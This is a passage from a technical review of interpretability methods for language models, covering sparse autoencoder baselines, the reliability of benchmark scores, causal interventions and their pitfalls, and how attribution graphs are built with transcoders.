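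Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Each design had only three runs, so a non-significant gap doesn't show that two designs are equally good. The editing test was also unlikely to detect a gap at layer 19 of Gemma or in Llama, where every dictionary, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails at one half of the task and succeeds at the other.

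### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained dictionary overall, but it is also the least random of the three designs. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn a soft-frozen direction a long way towards a meaningful one.

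Korznikov and colleagues reply by showing that there is a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance that any of the 73,728 random starting points is close enough to a given true direction for a soft-frozen direction to match it exactly. But their calculation doesn't rule out a partial match, such as a cosine of 0.6, which could be enough for an edit to work.

The paper's results suggest that small movements in the directions matter a great deal. Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, which seems to support the paper's view that learned directions add little. But freezing the directions completely lowered the score to 0.56, and explained variance fell from 0.69 to 0.43. Even at a limit of 0.95, a direction can have a cosine of 0.31 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one, about 15 times the typical chance value. On both measures, most of the gain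 from training the directions seems to come from this small movement. Probing scores don't show this pattern, so probing is a poor test of whether the directions are right.

The researchers also found that ordinary training changes directions little at first. After 5% of the training steps, one JumpReLU dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their starting points. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, but dictionaries from different seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. In Pythia 410M, with enough training, they became more than four times as similar as random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens, but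 some of the experiments on agreement between seeds used 8 billion. Longer training might therefore have widened the gap between trained and frozen dictionaries.

Other researchers have since compared trained and frozen dictionaries by their effects on the network. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that ablating features from a trained dictionary had 2.1 times the effect of ablating features from an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of ablating features from a soft-frozen one. The smaller difference was still statistically significant, though the paper adds that the result depends on how tightly the baseline is frozen. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cites a test by Makelov and colleagues of whether changing a few features can control how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a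 drink to". A frozen decoder did much worse on this test than trained dictionaries.

The frozen baselines therefore show that some popular scores are too easy to achieve, but not that trained dictionaries are nearly random. Korznikov and colleagues go further in their summary, where they write that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe the findings as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

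### An audit of the standard tests

Many of these scores come from the SAEBench tests. Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, including sae-probes, a newer version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five. Chanin is one of SAEBench's creators.

Chanin first checked whether a measure gives the same dictionary the same score each time, by scoring one Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Chanin also calculated the smallest difference that comparing two single scores could reliably detect.

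| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Original probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing, success at changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If these thresholds apply to Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, their 0.03 gap in label scores is probably real, but a 0.03 gap in probing could be noise if it comes from a single comparison.

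The second check was whether scores rise as a dictionary trains, and two measures failed it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with probes for several related classes, such as professions. It removes the features most important to one class and checks whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With 500 features removed, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training made the dictionaries worse. With ten removed, the standard setting, SCR still fell for two of the four dictionaries.

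For the third check, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known, and added a perfect dictionary made from those directions. The perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Removing more features made SCR worse, and with 500 removed, dictionaries that had recovered the true directions better tended to score lower. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

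Probing did better, as its scores generally rose with recovery. The correlations were 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that combined directions the dictionary could be expected to learn with rarer ones. However, a dictionary can get a near-perfect probing score with mediocre recovery. On the easiest tasks, nearly every dictionary scored above 0.99 when it could use 16 features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not run the same check on label scores or causal editing, because artificial directions have no meaning in words and no language model uses them.

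Developers usually need to compare similar dictionaries, and the tests were weakest at this. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes, and the overall causal editing score. For several others, including the original one-feature probing test, each seed gave a different winner. A developer who ran such a test once could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better design. Both the training checks and the comparison of variants used a single language model, Gemma 2 2B, so the results may differ in other models.

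### Which scores are informative

| Score | Evidence that it separates better dictionaries from worse ones | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Trained dictionaries beat frozen ones in every comparison | It can be high when recovery is below 10%, or when the network is random |
| Automated label score | It is much lower with a frozen encoder | It is often as high for random networks as for trained ones |
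| Probing | It rises with recovery of known features, and is most precise with many data sets | It hardly depends on directions, and can be near its maximum when recovery is mediocre |
| Causal editing | It is lower with frozen directions in one layer of Gemma 2 2B | It stays near 0.5 in layers where no dictionary's edits work well |
| SCR and TPP | Neither passes all of Chanin's checks | They can fall as training improves the dictionary |

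No single score in the table is enough to show that a dictionary is meaningful. The most convincing evidence would be low reconstruction error and good results on sae-probes, both clearly better than those of frozen dictionaries with the same training data and settings. Korznikov and colleagues recommend comparing any new design with frozen dictionaries, using several seeds. Agreement between those seeds, and a further comparison with a randomised network, would help to show that the dictionary reflects something the network learned.

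Average label scores usually give every sampled feature equal weight, although some features contribute far more to activations than others, so a dictionary can score well even if its most important features are badly labeled. In hundreds of dictionaries that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. The features that contributed most were also systematically less interpretable. A researcher who relies on one of these features in an explanation should test its label separately, using texts chosen to expose its errors.

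## Testing whether the network uses a feature

A feature can track a concept perfectly even if the network never uses it. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore cannot affect anything later in the network. A feature whose direction lay in those dimensions could predict sentiment correctly on every new text, but changing it would not affect the output. Testing it on more texts would never reveal this, so researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

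### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a feature by setting its strength to zero or to an average value. Steering strengthens or reverses a feature. Patching runs the network on two texts and copies a feature's strength, or a larger part of the activation, from one run into the other.

| Intervention | What an effect shows | What an effect leaves open | Why there may be no effect |
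|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output on these texts depends on the part that researchers removed | Whether that part carries the concept in the label | Another part may do the same job |
| Steering | Pushing the activation this way can produce the behaviour | Whether the network ever produces the behaviour this way | The push may be too weak |
| Patching | Copying this part from the other text is enough to change the output | Whether this part has that effect in an unedited run | The rest of the activation may still carry the old value |

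Researchers can remove a feature in more than one way. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes the difference between the statements, while setting it to 0 pushes it well below its value on either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places such edits on a scale of "doses", where 1 is the original value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Changing the feature from 5 to a strength of 0 is then a dose of −4. Setting a feature to zero or to an average value gives a different dose for every text, so two studies that both report an "ablation" may have made very different edits.

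### Keeping the reconstruction error

An edit made through a sparse autoencoder can also change more than the feature. The original activation is *h* = *Dz* + *c* + *e*, where *e* is the reconstruction error. If a researcher changes the strengths from *z* to *z*′ and passes on *Dz*′ + *c*, the error disappears as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps it:

*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

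Suppose an activation is (2.2, 1.4), and the rest of the network adds the two numbers to get a score for the word "great". The dictionary has no offset and describes the activation with "sentiment" (1, 0) at strength 2 and "film" (0, 1) at strength 1, which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.4).

| Edit | Activation passed on | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.2, 1.4) | 3.6 | 0 |
| Reconstruct only | (2, 1) | 3.0 | −0.6 |
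| Ablate "sentiment", drop the error | (0, 1) | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| Ablate "sentiment", keep the error | (0.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | −2.0 |

Dropping the error makes the sentiment feature appear to cause a change of 2.6, but 0.6 of that comes from the missing error. Even a feature with no effect would appear to cause a change of 0.6. The two effects add here only because the rest of the network is a sum. In a real network they can interact, so subtracting the effect of plain reconstruction is not a reliable correction.

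Keeping the error also has drawbacks. The error may contain some of the concept, as it does here, where 0.2 of the first number remains after the ablation. The edited activation may also be one that no real text would produce.

### A patch that works by the wrong route

In the earlier three-number example, an edit raised a review's score by a route the network had not used. That example builds on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. The same thing can happen with only two numbers. Suppose a positive review produces the activation (2, 0) and a negative one (−2, 0). Later layers ignore the first number and add the second to a score. Sentiment affects the score by a separate route, which adds 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one.

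The first number is called "disconnected" because it tracks sentiment but cannot affect the score. The second is called "dormant" because it could affect the score but is the same for both reviews. Patching along the diagonal (1, 1), which combines the two numbers, replaces the diagonal part of the negative review's activation, (−1, −1), with that of the positive review's, (1, 1). This adds (2, 2) to the negative review's activation.

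| Part copied from the positive into the negative review | Resulting activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 0) | −1 |
| First number | (2, 0) | −1 |
| Second number | (−2, 0) | −1 |
| Both numbers | (2, 0) | −1 |
| Diagonal part | (0, 2) | 1 |

The diagonal patch gives the negative review the same score as the positive review. But neither review produces an activation like (0, 2), and the route that normally carries sentiment still contributes −1. A dictionary feature could mislead in the same way if its encoder detected sentiment from the first number and its decoder wrote to the second.

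Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the recipient's name in sentences that mention Mary and John and then say that John gave something to someone. Earlier research had found attention heads that detect the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers that use this position to copy the other name, "Mary". The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

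The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names. This method trains a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. They then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
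|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned. In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means ignored by the main heads that copy the name, all three patches had similar effects. The researchers concluded that the residual stream direction was faithful to the network's computation.

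### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that removing the disconnected part of a direction, which doesn't affect the output, can make a correct direction look wrong. In their example, a network turns an input *x* into (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries *x* to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. But part of this direction is disconnected, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect.

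They also note that the MLP patches in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Patches in their own work often produce the predicted answer at much higher rates, about 85% in one study.

The first objection shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. But it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP activation had no such effect, since patching all three numbers in Wu and colleagues' network has the full effect. The second objection is weaker because several parts of a network often contribute to the same function, so one part can have a substantial effect without flipping the answer by itself.

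Another reading, that the network has two sentiment signals that always cancel out, is harder to exclude. In the two-number example, the positive review's activation (2, 0) is also the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second numbers cancel. Makelov and colleagues think such a pair of signals is unlikely in real networks, because their argument predicts one in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts. They accept that the question depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units.

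Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use the whole-activation patch as a general check. On the public benchmark CausalGym, directions found by distributed alignment search typically score two to three times as high as the whole activation. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-number example, the diagonal (1, 1) raises the negative review's score by 2 and the other diagonal lowers it by 2.

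Training that rewards a larger effect tends to find such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared. But their check measures the size of an effect, so it cannot show that a direction is right. In Wu and colleagues' network, for example, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) has exactly the same effect as the whole activation.

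Sparse autoencoders should be less prone to this problem, because their usual training rewards reconstruction rather than effects on the output. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the one with the largest effect may reintroduce it.

### When removing a used part changes nothing

Ablation can also miss a part that the network does use. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with two tiny models. In both, the output is *x* plus the contribution of a second part, and the input sets *x* to 3. In the first model, the second part contributes 0 when *x* is intact and 3 when *x* is ablated, so the output is 3 either way. In the other model, the second part always subtracts *x*, so the output is 0 either way. Ablating *x* doesn't change the output of either model, although *x* supplies the whole output in the first and never affects the output in the other.

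GPT-2 Small behaves rather like the first model when it completes sentences about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads that copy the name changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

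Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single parts of the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method measures each attention head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the main heads in particular, not just to damage in general.

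Ahmad and colleagues argue that many apparent backups are really counterweights, which oppose a signal all the time. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like compensation. To test this, they changed one or two key neurons in steps in each of four language models that judged statements true or false. If a backup switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. But the contributions of 68 of the 81 directions followed a sloping straight line, and 52 of these directions were counterweights. In the GPT-2 naming task, the contributions of seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, and all seven heads were counterweights.

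A small ablation effect does not show that a part is irrelevant. If a part adds 5 to the output and a later part always responds by subtracting 2, removing the first part also removes the subtraction. The output then changes by 3, which is the first part's true net effect. If a backup switches on only after the removal, the measured effect is smaller than the part's normal contribution. Several features in a dictionary may also carry the same concept, so removing one may have little effect. Researchers can check for this by removing related features together.

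### Tests where part of the answer is known

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested dictionaries on this task because earlier research had worked out much of how GPT-2 Small completes these sentences. They first built a supervised dictionary from three known properties: the repeated name, the other name and their order. The feature for "the other name is Mary" was the average activation on such sentences minus the average on all sentences. To change Mary to a new name, they subtracted the feature for Mary and added the feature for the new name.

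The researchers compared each edit with the result of patching in the activations from a sentence that had the other name. The supervised edits led to the same predicted word as patching more than 80% of the time. For sparse autoencoders, the researchers used a search to choose the features that would bring each activation closest to its target. The search didn't use labels, so badly worded labels could not affect the result.

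Editing two to six features from dictionaries trained only on sentences of this kind could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name of the correct answer. Results for the repeated name were mostly unclear, because the prediction often matched the intended result even without an edit. With dictionaries trained on ordinary web text, it often took edits to 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. These dictionaries did about as well as ones trained on the task with their feature directions frozen at random values.

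This is evidence against those particular dictionaries, which the researchers had not tuned exhaustively. It shows that a dictionary can contain well-labelled features for a task and still not separate the task's variables well enough to change them one at a time.

The researchers also found a variable that the network uses but the sparse autoencoders mostly miss. One attention head uses both the repeated and the non-repeated name, and removing either changes the model's preference by a similar amount. But the autoencoders learned many features for the non-repeated names and few for the repeated ones, whose directions are slightly weaker. When the researchers weakened the stronger directions, the autoencoders learned more features for the repeated names.

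### Steering with published features

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B using features from the openly released Llama Scope dictionaries. Some features worked as labelled. Strengthening a coffee feature changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and strengthening a feature for regret and sadness gave a cheerful sentence about summer a sad tone. Features in the middle layers worked best. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it often changed little.

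Other results were less predictable:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a steering strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6. At 8, the grammar began to break down.
- A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at every strength reported.
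- Suppressing a late-layer feature labelled "references to coffee" made the model avoid the word "coffin" and write "casket" instead.

These failures have different explanations. The coffin feature is active on the letters "coff", so steering showed that its label was wrong but supported the idea that the feature affects the output. The tennis result may be partly noise. Ronge and colleagues generated text by random sampling with a single fixed seed, and any small change might switch the output between baseball and soccer if the two were almost equally likely. Their examples show that a sensible label and success at one steering strength are not enough to predict the effect of another strength. They present the examples as illustrations rather than a representative sample, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often steering fails.

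### Controls for a causal claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several controls, each of which tests a different alternative explanation:

- A null edit runs the whole procedure but leaves the feature's strength unchanged. Any effect must come from the procedure, such as a dropped reconstruction error.
- A random edit of equal size shows whether the feature's direction matters. If random edits also turn baseball into soccer, the tennis feature deserves no credit for it. Directions between real activations make a stricter comparison, as they did for reconstruction errors.
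- Replacement values from real texts keep a feature within its normal range. They don't guarantee a natural activation, however. The diagonal patch used a value from a real review and still produced (0, 2).
- Off-target measurements show what else changes. An edit meant to suppress coffee should leave coffins alone.

Different claims need different controls. An edit with side effects may still show that a feature influences the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature represents only one concept. For a claim about the unedited network, it is also useful to patch the whole activation at the same place and to repeat an ablation after removing likely backups. Neither check tests a whole chain of features, which requires intervening on the links between them.

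### Agreement across many interventions

Defenders of these methods can argue that one successful edit may be a coincidence, but hundreds of correct predictions are unlikely to be. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that the more often a network responds to patches as a proposed explanation predicts, the more confidence we should have in it. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, fitted each of their lines to three doses and then predicted the results of two doses in between, typically to within 9% of the full range of the response. Any smooth curve through the three points might have predicted the results nearly as well, but predictions based on a mistaken account of the neurons' role could easily have failed.

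Patching, ablation and steering can agree perfectly, and not by coincidence, yet still identify the wrong route. In the two-number example, the diagonal patch has the predicted effect for every pair of reviews, reversing the score when the sentiments differ and leaving it unchanged when they match. Ablating the diagonal part by setting it to its average of zero lowers the positive review's score from 1 to 0, and steering by strengthening that part raises the score. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction likewise kept its effect on new names and sentence templates.

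The defenders' argument is therefore strongest when the tests include one that would give a different result if the effect used another route. Patching the whole activation is such a test in the two-number example. The network's weights can provide another, because they show which parts are directly connected before anyone edits anything. Ahmad and colleagues could predict fairly well how strongly a direction would respond from how closely its input weights matched the key neurons' output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

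## How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is meant to show the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output. Changing one feature and watching the output shows little about those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that open tools now use, and applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

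### Why autoencoder features are hard to link

Suppose one dictionary describes the activation before an MLP and another describes the activation after it. To draw an arrow from "sentiment" in the first to "rave review" in the second, a researcher has to know how much "sentiment" contributes to "rave review". Because the MLP is nonlinear, that contribution can depend on how active other features are. If a neuron computes ReLU(*s* + *f* − 1), where *s* and *f* are the strengths of "sentiment" and "film", raising *s* from 0 to 1 does nothing when *f* is 0 but adds 1 to the neuron's value when *f* is 1.

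Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that autoencoder features typically combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can still estimate the links by ablating every active feature in turn, which takes a separate model run for each. They can also use gradients, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *circuit-tracer* as faster but less accurate.

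A transcoder avoids the problem by standing in for the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input *x* and learns to predict the MLP's output *y*:

*z* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*ŷ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training reduces the sum of ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² and a sparsity penalty, and leaves the language model unchanged. In the example, a transcoder could learn a feature for praise of films with the score *s* + *f* − 1, to which sentiment and film each add a definite amount. The nonlinearity remains, but it is now within a single feature, whose activation is either zero or equal to its score.

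Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as autoencoders on sparsity, interpretability and preserving the model's behaviour. But researchers assume more when they interpret a transcoder feature than an autoencoder feature, because they take it to describe a step in a computation rather than part of a state. A transcoder could predict the MLP's output correctly using steps that the MLP doesn't take.

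### Features that write to several layers

The simplest approach is to train one transcoder for each MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs from per-layer transcoders of this kind, with 163,840 features each. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. For layer 3, the calculation is

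*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*E*₃*x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the residual stream that the layer reads, *a*₃ is the list of strengths of the features that read it, and *D*₁₃ holds the directions that layer 1's features write to layer 3. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the total squared error plus a penalty for each active feature:

λ tanh(*c* × *length* × *strength*)

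The length is calculated from all the feature's decoder directions together, and the researchers choose the settings λ and *c*. Tanh is about 0.10 at 0.1, 0.76 at 1 and 0.995 at 3, and never exceeds 1. Unlike the L1 penalty, this penalty is therefore hardly larger for a very strong feature than for a fairly strong one.

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter because networks often repeat a signal across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders had a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1. Networks may repeat signals because the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so a model has to amplify old information to keep it readable. Leaving out the repetition makes a graph easier to read, but gives it a different causal structure from the network's.

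Cross-layer transcoders take more compute per feature because each feature needs separate directions for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The largest dictionaries they trained themselves were bigger than both of these.

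| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, over all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Even with three times as many features, the dictionary for Haiku left almost twice as large a share of the MLP outputs unexplained.

### The replacement model

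The replacement model is the original network with each MLP's output overwritten by the transcoder's prediction. Attention works as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well this model copies the original by comparing the two models' most likely next tokens. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the tokens matched in about 50% of cases.

The cases came from a random sample of a public text collection, but the researchers kept only those in which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. Dropping the confident predictions removes easy cases, such as the end of a common phrase, so the match on ordinary text may well be higher. Dropping the original model's mistakes could have the opposite effect. Either way, a copy whose predictions differ from the original's about half of the time on such text is too inaccurate to use as a direct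 explanation of the original. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, and the transcoder was never trained on these altered activations.

### Making the copy exact for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a second copy, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. It corrects the transcoder's errors and removes two remaining obstacles to drawing arrows between features.

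One obstacle is attention. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The copying is linear, but the head computes the weights nonlinearly. The other obstacle is normalization. Before each layer processes the residual stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size, so the effect of one feature depends on everything else in the stream.

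The local replacement model differs from the original in three ways:

- It uses transcoder features in place of the MLPs.
- It fixes the attention weights and the divisors at the values they had when the original model processed this prompt.
- At every layer and token position, it adds back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

With the errors added, the copy's output on the prompt exactly equals the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because it would occur with any transcoder. Even if every feature were always off, the errors would supply the whole MLP output and the match would still be perfect. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. It is more informative to measure how much of the output passes through features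 instead of errors, and to test whether the copy responds to changes as the original does.

### Nodes and edges

The graph describes the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges? |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The vector of one token in the prompt | No |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | No |
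| Output | One candidate for the next token | Yes |

Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, added in order of probability until they total 95%, with a maximum of ten. An error node can raise or lower the values of other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced the error.

The edge from a source feature to a target is

edge = (strength of the source) × (link weight)

An edge's weight is the total contribution the source's output makes to the target's input along every linear route between them. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads, whose attention weights are now fixed. Routes through other features are excluded because the graph shows them as separate edges.

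Suppose a "Digital" feature adds (1, 2) to the residual stream at its position for each unit of its strength. An attention head gives that position a weight of 0.3 and copies the vector unchanged to the end of the prompt, where a "say DA" feature reads only the second number. The link weight is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If "Digital" has a strength of 2, the edge between the two features is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The table adds an "Analytics" feature with a strength of 3 and an error node. All the numbers are invented.

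| Source | Edge to "say DA" | Edge to the output "DAG" |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "Analytics" | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Error node | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Say DA" | – | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The edges into "say DA" add up to 2.5, exactly the score its encoder computes. If the feature's threshold is 1.2, it is active with a strength of 2.5. The edges into "DAG" likewise add up to the copy's score for that token.

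An edge is a share of the target's input, which is not the same as the effect of removing the source. Removing "Analytics" would lower the input to "say DA" to 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off. The score for "DAG" would then drop by 2.6, from 3.0 to 0.4. Adding up the edges would give a drop of only 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.8.

Researchers could in principle draw one graph for the whole model, because the part of a link weight that stays in the residual stream is the same for every prompt. But millions of features share the stream, and nearly all of them have some link weight to each other, including pairs that are never active together. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150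 million tokens. A graph for a single prompt avoids most of this interference by including only active features, but it describes only that prompt.

### Pruning

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output and add up the products.

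In the small graph, "say DA" supplies 2.0 of the 3.0 going into the output, so its influence is 0.67. "Analytics" directly supplies 20% of the output's input, which gives it an influence of 0.20. It also supplies 1.5 of the 2.9 going into "say DA", using absolute values, which adds 0.67 × 0.52 = 0.34. Its total influence is 0.54, compared with 0.34 for "Digital" and 0.11 for the error node.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, stopping by default before their combined share of the total influence passes about 80%. In this example, "say DA" and "Analytics" make up 73%, and adding "Digital" would bring the figure to 93%. The algorithm therefore drops "Digital", even though it provides almost half of the input to "say DA". A second step removes weak edges between the remaining nodes. In real graphs, the default settings, which the researchers chose by hand, typically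 cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while the share of behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.

The next table shows the trade-off for a prompt that the model completes with another acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
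|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For a prompt about interviews with patent examiners, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 before pruning and the per-layer graph scored 0.37. So even in the better graph, about 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

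A more accurate replacement model does not always produce a more complete graph. In a study across five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report an attempt to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's by training GPT-2 transcoders further. A standard measure of the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

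### Labels and groups

Researchers then label the remaining features. The easiest to label are early-layer features that respond to particular words and late-layer features that promote particular next tokens, which get labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues mostly labelled features themselves because they found human labels more reliable than automated ones.

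Human labels can still be wrong. When the team studied two-digit addition, it could run all 10,000 problems and chart exactly when a feature was active. The charts showed that it had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text. For example, it had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when the feature was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such mistakes are harder to find when researchers can't test every case, as with features for refusing requests.

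Even a pruned graph often contains several features that seem to do the same job, so the researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". For instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for an acronym. Grouping also helps with features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

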